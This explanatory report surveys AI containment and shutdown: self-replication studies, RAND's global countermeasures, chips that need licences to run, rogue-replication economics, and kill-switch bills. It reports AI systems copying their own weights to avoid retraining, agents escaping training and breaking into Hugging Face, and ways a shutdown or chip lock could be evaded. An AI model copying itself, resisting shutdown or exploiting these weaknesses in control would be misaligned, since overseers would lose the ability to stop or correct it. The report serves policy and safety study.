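To spread on its own, a model also has to try, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by late 2025. Attempts do happen in situations that encourage them. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.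 But a person with an open model can simply tell it to spread, as Palisade did, and the first real case seems more likely to start that way.

### RAND's three global options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do quickly and by itself against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three drastic measures and leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

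A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an **electromagnetic pulse**, which induces a voltage in anything conductive. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy a small component. The pulse would affect unshielded electronics and probably the power grid, which the AI also needs.

The pulse would miss much of what is indoors. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same wire would pick up about 50 volts, and large computing facilities may well be better shielded than most buildings. The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The detonations would also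 damage the power and communications that people needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might respond as if it were one.

Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be viable. If the AI is at a few known sites, authorities can cut their power instead. If it is everywhere, they would need hundreds of warheads and still couldn't know in advance how much equipment would survive.

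**Shutting down the internet.** This would destroy no copies, but it could keep them from spreading and working together. Vermeer looks at three methods:

- The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to do it at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the internet's address book, could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers store copies of the entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses and skip the address book.
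- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and, counting planned ones, more than 600 cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would miss satellites and private links.

Any of these measures would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial plants. Vermeer thinks that the first two measures may be feasible for a while, but that a full physical shutdown isn't. Afterwards, people would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

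A partial shutdown might do more good than this suggests, for the same reason that Lampson's cap on leaks was useful. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes and would take 11 days to copy over a link slowed to 1 megabit per second. A message between two existing copies would still arrive in well under a second, so slow links would hinder the AI's spread much more than its coordination.

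Vermeer describes two kinds of AI program that could be sent after a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Neither would reach machines that the rogue AI had secured against intruders. The vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners. Vermeer would ideally give them an off-switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

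A hunter AI needs enough freedom to beat an unrestricted opponent and enough restrictions to stay under human control, and it may be impossible to have both. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on hijacked machines for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. They also depend on solving the problems described in the earlier sections, because people would have to box and test the hunter, and be able to stop it, during an emergency.

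He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. Shutting down the internet too early would strand the AI tools, which presumably travel over the same network as the system they are meant to stop.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread globally, so governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. This is convincing for one country acting alone at short notice, which is all he set out to study. It applies less to what many countries could do with a plan they had already rehearsed. He told Hall in 2026 that a local off-switch was technically trivial and a global one almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. Local measures depend on defenders knowing where the system is running.

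Governments would also want to know whose system it was. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. Hugging Face could delete its intruders without knowing whose they were, but a president would need to know when deciding whether to blame another country.

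### Chips that need permission to run

An off-switch in the hardware would avoid the search for a willing operator at each site. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed AI chips that work only while they have a valid "operating license". Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described a similar keep-alive signal to Hall, with a message that has to reach each data-centre chip every minute. A scheme of this type could work as follows:

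1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. A licensing authority holds the matching secret key.
2. The chip sends the authority its number and a new random value.
3. The authority signs a message that permits this chip to run until a certain time. The message includes the random value, so nobody can reuse an old permission.
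4. The chip checks the signature and runs until the time is up.
5. If no new permission has arrived by then, the chip stops.

An AI can avoid shutdown by blocking a stop command, but not by blocking a keep-alive signal, because the system shuts down when that signal stops arriving. Backup power doesn't help either, since the system needs the signal as well as electricity to run.

The designers have to choose how long a permission lasts. If it lasts a minute, the authority can stop a chip within a minute, but if the authority's computers fail for longer than that, every chip in the scheme stops, including those a hospital relies on. If it lasts 30 days, nobody will notice a weekend's outage, but a chip will on average have 15 days left when the authority decides to stop it, whereas Palisade's agent crossed three continents in under three hours.

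The authority also has to know which chips to stop. Sending a signal to a chip doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so if nobody has traced the copies, the authority can only stop all the chips or none of them.

The lock also wouldn't cover chips that people have already bought, unless those chips contain something that engineers can adapt. Suppose that every new chip had the lock from tomorrow, and that the total computing power in service doubled each year, which is an invented figure. Ignoring old chips that wear out, chips without the lock would still supply half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. An eighth of the world's AI computing power would be plenty for a rogue AI. The scheme was also never meant for cheap devices like those in Zhou and Freeman's tests, and products such as ovens are unlikely to be licensed by the minute.

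According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. An AI on a hijacked server would have to defeat the lock through software, which careful engineering can make difficult, whereas an owner with a laboratory can open the chip. The lock would therefore work better against an AI hiding on machines whose owners want it gone than against a government that has decided to protect its copy. CNAS also suggests that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips include the lock.

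Whoever holds the secret key could switch off a competitor's or another country's data centres, or threaten to. Anyone who stole the key, including a rogue AI, could sign permissions for any chip, and the off-switch would stop working.

Splitting the key among several authorities helps, but every split has a drawback. If all five of a group of authorities must sign a permission, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a single corrupt authority can keep a rogue AI running. If three are needed, it takes three refusals to stop the chips and three signatures to keep them running. This is probably the most sensible of these arrangements, but it is also the slowest in an emergency if the officials can't agree.

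### Running costs, data centres and policing

In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. Even if nobody could switch these agents off directly, they would still need money, machines and a way to avoid the police.

Renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The larger Qwen model needs two better chips, at about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Each copy would have to earn that much to keep running. It could commit fraud, but that attracts attention. The forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* argues that honest work, such as freelancing or running a small software business, would be much harder to detect. Honest work may not pay well, though. If the copy runs on a published model, its customers can rent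 the same model themselves, so it can't charge much more than its running costs.

An AI that steals its computing power leaves its victims to pay for it. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that breaks into computers and uses their graphics chips to run the AI model that plans its next break-in. A business may notice that its most expensive chips are busy all night, but the owner of a smart oven probably won't notice that the oven's chip is busy.

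The need for large data centres limits how capable the population can become more than it limits whether the population survives. Scattered copies can keep running, but they would struggle to train a frontier model to replace themselves, so defenders with data centres should pull ahead. The copies could stay fairly close by switching to newer published models, which AISI estimated were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. However, an agent with its own goals might hesitate to hand over to a model that doesn't share its goals.

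To be effective, policing has to remove copies faster than they multiply, but it doesn't have to find every one. Suppose copies would double every three days if nobody interfered, and defenders remove half of any group within ten days, the median time Air and colleagues cite for a company to detect an intrusion. One copy then becomes about 128 within a month. If defenders cut the ten days to two, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 30 in the same time. Repairing the flaw that the copies use to spread would also slow their doubling.

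These figures assume an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. A limited supply would itself slow growth, and the shortage of exposed servers with suitable chips is an obstacle for now. Cheap household devices are much more plentiful, but few have anyone watching for intruders, so their internet providers might have to detect intrusions.

Costs and policing would probably keep a population of today's models small, if governments made the effort. This is less likely for a system that is good at hiding, which METR's agents in early 2026 were not, and even less likely for one that a government protects. If the model had been published, defenders would have to keep looking even after shutting down every running copy, because the weights would still be on thousands of hard drives.

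## Who can order a shutdown, and whether they would

A developer can usually switch off its own model without anyone's permission. The law matters when the developer doesn't want to, or never built a reliable way to do it. Very few laws deal with either case, although politicians have proposed several since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the break-in public. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

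It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. A company comes under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to write rules requiring each of these companies to keep four abilities ready:

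- to stop the system producing output
- to cut off users' access
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that look dangerous or illegal
- to shut the system down.

Companies would need these abilities all the time, but the secretary could order a company to use them only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
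2. The system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting at its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario", which is a much wider sense than the one used here, because it includes systems that their operators could stop in a second.

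None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.)

Because three of the four kinds require no actual harm, the secretary wouldn't always have to wait for a disaster. But the secretary can't act on a known danger alone. If engineers discovered that anyone could trick the model running a port's cranes into dropping containers on people, the secretary couldn't order anything until the model did something on the list. The bill tells the department to consider making companies prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, for when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but it doesn't let the secretary order those measures at that stage.

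A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and warn users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

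### Two cases the bill is supposed to cover

Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the July break-in and a case in June. The bill's text does not clearly cover either one.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two difficulties in applying the bill to the July break-in. The break-in began inside a test, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were hardly a controlled environment, but the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming and leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

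The second point depends on what "such technology" means in the definition of a company. If it means each system separately, the bill doesn't cover the prototype. It also doesn't cover any model released this year, since that model earned nothing last year, so the bill would always miss the newest models. If it means all of a company's large systems together, the bill covers both OpenAI and its prototype. The second reading makes more sense, but a court might disagree, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

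Even under a bill that clearly applied, an order would have come too late. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a day after staff began stopping the runs. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, so the report was due on 4 August, ten days after OpenAI ended all use of the prototype.

The bill might have done more good in May. The agents that reached the internet that month were in training, which arguably doesn't count as testing. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw then, the report would have been due about a month before the break-in.

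The exclusion for testing would be better if it covered only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. Dropping it entirely would be a mistake, because companies would then have to report every test that found a problem, and might search less hard for problems.

The June case involved a different law. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

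Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law, which is fair. But a method for getting around safeguards doesn't clearly fit any of the four incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act, so the export law covered a case that the bill might not.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone would have to reintroduce it.

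### Other laws and proposals

The Senate's own bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would make companies build an emergency off-switch for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Kennedy tried to pass it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. If Bostrom is right that people need controls in place before superintelligence arrives, a requirement that begins with superintelligence probably begins too late.

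California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law that followed, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft explained that companies would have to disclose the extent to which they could shut a model down, but wouldn't be required to have that ability.

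In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. It required a group of experts to make recommendations on independent oversight and an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Under the recommendations, released on 18 November, companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

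Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut a model down. All this requires legislation, which the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue.

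A requirement to demonstrate an ability is better than one to merely maintain it, for the same reason that hospitals test their emergency generators. The shorter deadline also seems right. But a power triggered by a refusal could not have been used in July, because OpenAI hadn't noticed its agents and so hadn't refused to stop them.

Congress could still cut some of this back. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps state laws where they are more protective.

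Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include ones that help to run the electricity supply or screen job applicants. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone it. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, so the requirement probably wouldn't cover an agent loose in its developer's own data centre.

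In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. The government's reason was that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, finds the decision understandable. He thinks one country can't run such a switch unless the providers and the whole infrastructure take part, according to *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026),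 a Slovenian report from Monitor.

That argument is convincing for a model running in Virginia, but it doesn't apply to one in a data centre outside London, because a British minister could order someone to switch that model off if the law allowed it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law | Overseers can stop a high-risk system |
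| US export controls | Law | Limits on who may use a model |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Safety frameworks and incident reports, but no off-switch |
| California's executive order | Issued in September | Recommendations only |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | Proof that a company can shut down, and a state power to order it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Ability to shut down, and a federal power to order it |
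| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill that Paul stopped in the Senate | An off-switch for superintelligent models |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Ability to shut down |
| UK emergency powers | Proposal that the government opposes | A state power to order a shutdown |

### Halting development everywhere

Nearly all of these measures are meant to stop a system that already exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. It uses "off switch" more broadly to mean the technical, legal and diplomatic ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, before anyone has built a system that people can't stop.

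Governments would have to locate the advanced chips, inspect the data centres that hold them, agree on which training runs to forbid, and be able to enforce the agreement. With all this in place, they could halt within days of deciding to, whereas today they would first have to spend years negotiating. (MIRI produced the 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI activities, cited earlier for its list of data-centre controls.)

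Halting the development of new frontier models would be easier than shutting down deployed ones. Training takes an enormous building full of chips, which can't be copied to another country as a model can. A model that nobody has trained can't resist a shutdown, and no hospital depends on it, so a halt to development could leave every existing service running.

A halt needs far more cooperation, though. A company can end its own test runs, but the United States and China would each have to believe that the other had stopped, and each would have a reason to cheat. The limit on computing would also have to fall as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a developer would need only a thirty-second of today's amount after five years, and inspectors would have to check many more buildings. A halt also does nothing about models that people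 have already published.

Governments would have to act without an incident to justify it, which is much harder politically than issuing the order in the AI Kill Switch Act. California's recommendations include a small step in this direction, a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

### Whether anyone would give the order

People can have a working switch and the authority to use it, and still not use it. The most obvious reason is money. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day. An alarm goes off, and if it is genuine, leaving the model on for another day will do $1 billion of damage. Counting everybody's losses, shutting down is worth it if the chance that the alarm is genuine is above 5%. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, or $100 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, shutting down is worth it to the developer only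 if the chance is above 50%. Between 5% and 50%, the developer does best by leaving the model on, even though everybody else should want it off.

An order with a fine of $20 million a day lowers the developer's threshold from 50% to 30%, which helps but isn't enough. A company whose model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, the annual total of that fine, would lose less by paying than by obeying if the fine were the only penalty. But the government could also take the company to court, and defying a public order in an emergency would be terrible for business. In June, Anthropic went further than the controls required. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new then, so it was presumably giving up less than it would have with a model that customers had relied on for years.

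Uncertainty makes officials even less willing to order a shutdown. When they have to decide, nobody knows whether the alarm is genuine, and most alarms aren't. An official who shuts down a popular service over a false alarm will get bad press that evening, and one who prevents a disaster may get the same coverage, because it is hard to prove that the disaster would have happened. Waiting for more evidence feels safe but uses up the time available to act. OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default is a sensible answer inside a company, and governments could similarly agree in advance on what would trigger a shutdown.

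Officials may also hesitate to order a shutdown when essential services depend on the model. A hospital may be unable to do its drug orders by hand, or an electricity network may use a model to match supply with demand. If switching the model off might black out a city, an official could reasonably decide that doing so was more dangerous than leaving it on. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that would lose a model they rely on.

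People also come to depend more on a model over time. A developer that would have withdrawn a model in its first week may be unwilling to consider it three years later, even though the off-switch still works. This is a problem for the bill, because its revenue threshold selects the systems that the most people already pay for.

### Falling back to an older model

After a shutdown, the dangerous model's users could move temporarily to an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions this option in one line, among the measures the department must consider requiring.

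Say a hospital uses a new model to check prescriptions, and its developer learns that copies of the model are helping with a cyberattack. The developer sends all of the hospital's requests to last year's model instead, with the instructions reworded to suit it. The hospital puts two more pharmacists on duty, because the old model misses more errors. Once engineers have fixed the new model, the hospital goes back to using it. The hospital and the developer can do all this in minutes only if they have tried it beforehand.

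In the example above, a fallback that preserved 80% of the model's value would cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 million a day to $10 million. The developer's threshold would drop from 50% to 10% even without a fine, which is a bigger improvement than the fine makes. Developers may still not pay for a fallback voluntarily, since much of the benefit goes to other people. There is therefore a decent case for requiring one, much as regulators require hospitals to have backup power.

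The old model has to be free of whatever is wrong with the new one, which is hard to guarantee because models from one developer share training data and methods. In July, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models related to its prototype. A rival's model might be a safer substitute, but it would be harder to fit into the hospital's software. The old model also has to be good enough. If the hospital has started using the new model for work that last year's couldn't do at all, only people can take over that work, and they may have moved to other jobs. Regulators could ask hospitals to keep such work to a minimum, but hospitals would then benefit less from the new model.

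### Objections to a shutdown power

Some people worry more about the officials who could order a shutdown than about the AI. The "catch," Stan (2026) writes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The Homeland Security secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement, and all three work for the president.

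The list of incidents is also a weak restraint. Its definition may miss the July break-in, but it would cover a great deal of trivial misbehaviour. Every day, a widely used model probably pursues some goal that its developer didn't intend, so an administration with a grudge against a company could usually find an incident.

Supporters can reply that the order has to be proportionate, that the secretary must report it to Congress, and that a court can review it. They can also point to June, when the government in effect switched off two models without any of these safeguards. If officials are going to shut models down anyway, a law with procedures is better than an improvised use of export controls. That is a good argument for having a law and for tightening this one, for instance by requiring serious harm or a real inability to stop the system.

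The due process complaint is that the company is punished before it gets a hearing. A company that takes the full 48 hours to appeal could wait up to seven days in all for the secretary's answer, which would cost it $350 million at $50 million a day. The company probably has to obey first, because an emergency power that waited for a hearing would be useless against agents that can cross three continents in an afternoon. But the emergency doesn't require the secretary to judge the appeal, or an unanswered appeal to count as denied. A judge who had to rule within two days would be fairer, and the model could stay off in the meantime.

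A shutdown mechanism could also be a target for attackers. Somebody who forged an order could stop the software of thousands of hospitals at once, and a company could try to provoke an incident involving a rival's model. The bill limits the first danger by leaving the switch with the developer. The government would only send an order, so it would hold no shutdown control that attackers could steal. Developers already have some means of cutting off their own services, which attackers can already target. The developer would still need a way to check that an order is genuine, such as a signature and a call to a known number, and the bill leaves that to the rules.

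Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups supporting the bill, answers the worry about innovation by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can stop their agents to release them sooner and win more customers. That is plausible for everyday failures, which customers notice and blame on the developer, but less so for rare disasters that mostly hurt people who aren't customers. Those disasters are the cases in which a government might need to order a shutdown.

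## Whether these measures matter only after control is lost

Making companies keep an off-switch is worthwhile only if off-switches add some safety. According to one common argument they don't, and neither do boxes:

1. An AI system either tries to do what people intend or it doesn't.
2. A system that does needs neither a box nor an off-switch. (Premise)
3. A system that doesn't will be capable enough to defeat both. (Premise)
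4. So boxes and off-switches add no safety in either case.

### Who accepts the dilemma

Hardly anyone defends all four steps, but some well-known writers come close. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something like step 3 on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they call an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete "safe, but useless". To get a cancer cure out of it, people have to let it affect the world, and then "you lose the safety in the process". The argument applies even to a strong-willed gatekeeper, because if she follows the AI's instructions to build a machine that no human understands, she is already acting as its arms and legs. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the same site, makes a similar case about off-switches, arguing that a smart AI would hide its plans until it was running somewhere that people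 wouldn't or couldn't turn off.

Yampolskiy seems even closer to accepting the conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". On the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026), he said that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. But he also said that isolating a system makes it "safer, not safe" and "buys you time", which is more than step 4 allows.

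Yudkowsky doesn't accept step 4 either. Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment to which he contributed, recommends designing an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. According to its *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should first ask how to make the AI want its off-switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. They should design the AI as though it will unexpectedly get internet access one day, but still keep it offline. Nuclear engineers similarly build a concrete shell around a reactor that they don't expect to melt down. Another Arbital page, *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, allows for a lever that cuts the power, as a last resort that might help a little. So these writers mostly object to relying on boxes and switches, but would still build them.

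### Good intentions and bad luck

Step 2 fails because a system can mean well and still need stopping. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) describes a hypothetical home robot that is told to remove all the round objects from a room and removes its owner's head. The robot isn't rebelling, and would presumably let anyone switch it off. Somebody could also hack a well-meaning system or feed it false information. Operators also have to decide on protection before they know which systems mean well.

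One reader raised a different version of step 2 in reply to *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post about switches that fire unless somebody keeps resetting them. Such a switch works only if the AI can't copy itself to other machines or persuade a person to copy it. The reader thought that anyone who could guarantee this had probably already solved alignment and wouldn't need the switch. But preventing copying is a security problem, and solving it doesn't require aligning the AI, just as a vault can protect money without changing burglars' motives.

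### The missing middle

Step 3 is plausible for a system far more capable than its operators. But step 1 classifies systems by their aims, and a system with bad aims can still be quite easy to stop. Step 3 therefore relies on an unstated assumption about how capable the system is.

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were in this middle group. They got through one box, ran outside it for more than eleven days, and stopped when staff ended their runs. METR found that agents early this year couldn't have survived a determined shutdown, so the rest of that generation belongs in the group too. People who use the same two-way split to argue that nobody needs to worry, because an AI short of superintelligence can simply be switched off, also overlook this group. The off-button didn't help during the eleven days before staff used it.

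A defender of the dilemma can reply that the middle range won't last, and that the systems above it are the ones that could kill everybody. Turchin's rough guess at where it ends is that people could control a system equal to about ten humans working together, but one equal to more than a thousand could break most defences. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, and the upper one doesn't look much better supported.

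How long AI systems take to go from easily stoppable to unstoppable matters more than the exact point at which they become unstoppable. Boxes and switches will do little if the change takes an afternoon, but if it takes five years, they will work during that time. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to start improving themselves around 2027, but says he doesn't know how long that process would take to run its course. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open.

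A box might also slow down an AI that is trying to improve itself in secret. Turchin points out that a boxed system can only use methods that it is already clever enough to find and that nobody watching will notice. For instance, building a second copy of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power, which operators can measure.

Yampolskiy worries that a new model may already be able to escape during testing, before people have decided whether to release it. This is a good objection to training a model on well-connected machines and boxing it only for the final tests. It is also a reason to start boxing earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, first got out during training.

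### Whether an off-switch matters only afterwards

The claim that an off-switch matters only after control is lost depends partly on the definition of "loss of control". On the intermediate definition, operators who can promptly stop a system with a switch haven't lost control of it. If the switch does nothing, they have lost control, but the switch didn't help. On this definition, an operator's own off-switch is useful only *before* the operator loses control, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

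The claim is more reasonable on the wider definition, because a developer who can't reliably predict an agent may still be able to end its session. A cloud provider's off-switch can also be useful after the developer has lost control.

In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky writes that many safety measures come into play only after something else has gone wrong, so other things may have gone wrong earlier without anyone noticing. The off-switch could be one of them. He concludes that designers should usually aim for an AI that leaves its safety measures alone, which is simpler than one that is eager to improve them. An eager AI might form its own view of what an off-switch should do.

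Even a switch used only in an emergency needs preparation. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline in 2016, 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally turned it back on during testing. The essay also compares a shutdown to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which the board reversed under pressure within days. It recommends rehearsals, clear criteria, and an independent official like the range safety officer who can destroy a failing rocket. Even with these preparations, it calls relying on shutdown "an extremely questionable safety plan".

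### Box and switch in the four situations

| Where the system is | What boxing can still do | What an off-switch can still do |
|---|---|---|
| In the box | Limit the damage and reveal attempts to get out | End the run at almost no cost |
| On its developer's machines | Keep it inside the company, or slow its way out | Stop it, once staff have found every process |
| On other people's machines, at known places | Stop it spreading, if the host isolates it | Stop it, if the host agrees |
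| Spread, hidden or defended | Protect machines it hasn't reached | Remove the copies that people can find |

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with UK Foreign Office officials, lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: it gains power quickly, people don't notice the danger, it has no single point of failure, people depend on it, it can defend itself, or it expands. Any one of these may be enough. They don't all arise at once, and the four situations differ mainly in which ones operators have to deal with.

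While a system is still in its box, the main obstacles to shutting it down are its speed and people's failure to notice a problem. Nobody relies on a system that is still being tested, and there is only one copy, in a known place. Shutdown is easier at this stage mostly because of the box, which gives people time to notice a problem and makes an unnecessary shutdown so harmless that they can act on slight suspicion.

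After an AI system escapes its sandbox onto its developer's machines, the company's network can act as a second, larger box. A cap on outgoing traffic still works at that point. Whether the off-switch works depends on how many processes the system has started and whether staff know about all of them.

In the third situation, the developer's box no longer contains the copy that escaped. The host can still isolate it or switch it off, but people may resist this. According to the essay, early resistance will probably come from dependence, including users' emotional attachment to their AI companions and businesses' reliance on the software. A cloud provider might readily delete an unknown program but hesitate to delete one that a hundred thousand people talk to every night.

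In the fourth situation there is no longer a single switch. People can remove copies as they find them, or turn to the drastic global options that Vermeer studied and that *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes for a general audience. Turchin suggests treating the whole outside world as the box. Governments would monitor networks for unusual activity and be able to switch off segments of the internet.

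He also describes a switch that would work without anyone having to find the escaped copies. Developers would build a hidden response into a model that made it stop when it read a certain string of characters, then put the string everywhere an escaped copy might look. But anyone who learned the string could also halt every legitimate copy, and a thief with the weights could try to train the response out. A variant would give the AI its maximum possible reward when it read the string, so that it had no reason to avoid it. Armstrong objected that the AI might then do something terrible to force people to use the string. Conitzer's design has the same weakness because it also rewards the AI for being shut down.

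Boxing loses most of its value once the system escapes, but an off-switch remains useful as long as someone who controls the machines it runs on is willing to press it.

### Uses before anything is lost

Most of a box's value comes while nothing is wrong. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, presents containers mainly as research equipment for studying a program with some protection from it. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* treats research on a boxed AI as a game that ends when the AI escapes or its developers release it. The players assume the AI will leave eventually and try to maximize the chance that it is aligned by then. By that standard, a box that holds for a year has succeeded if researchers made good progress on aligning the AI in that time.

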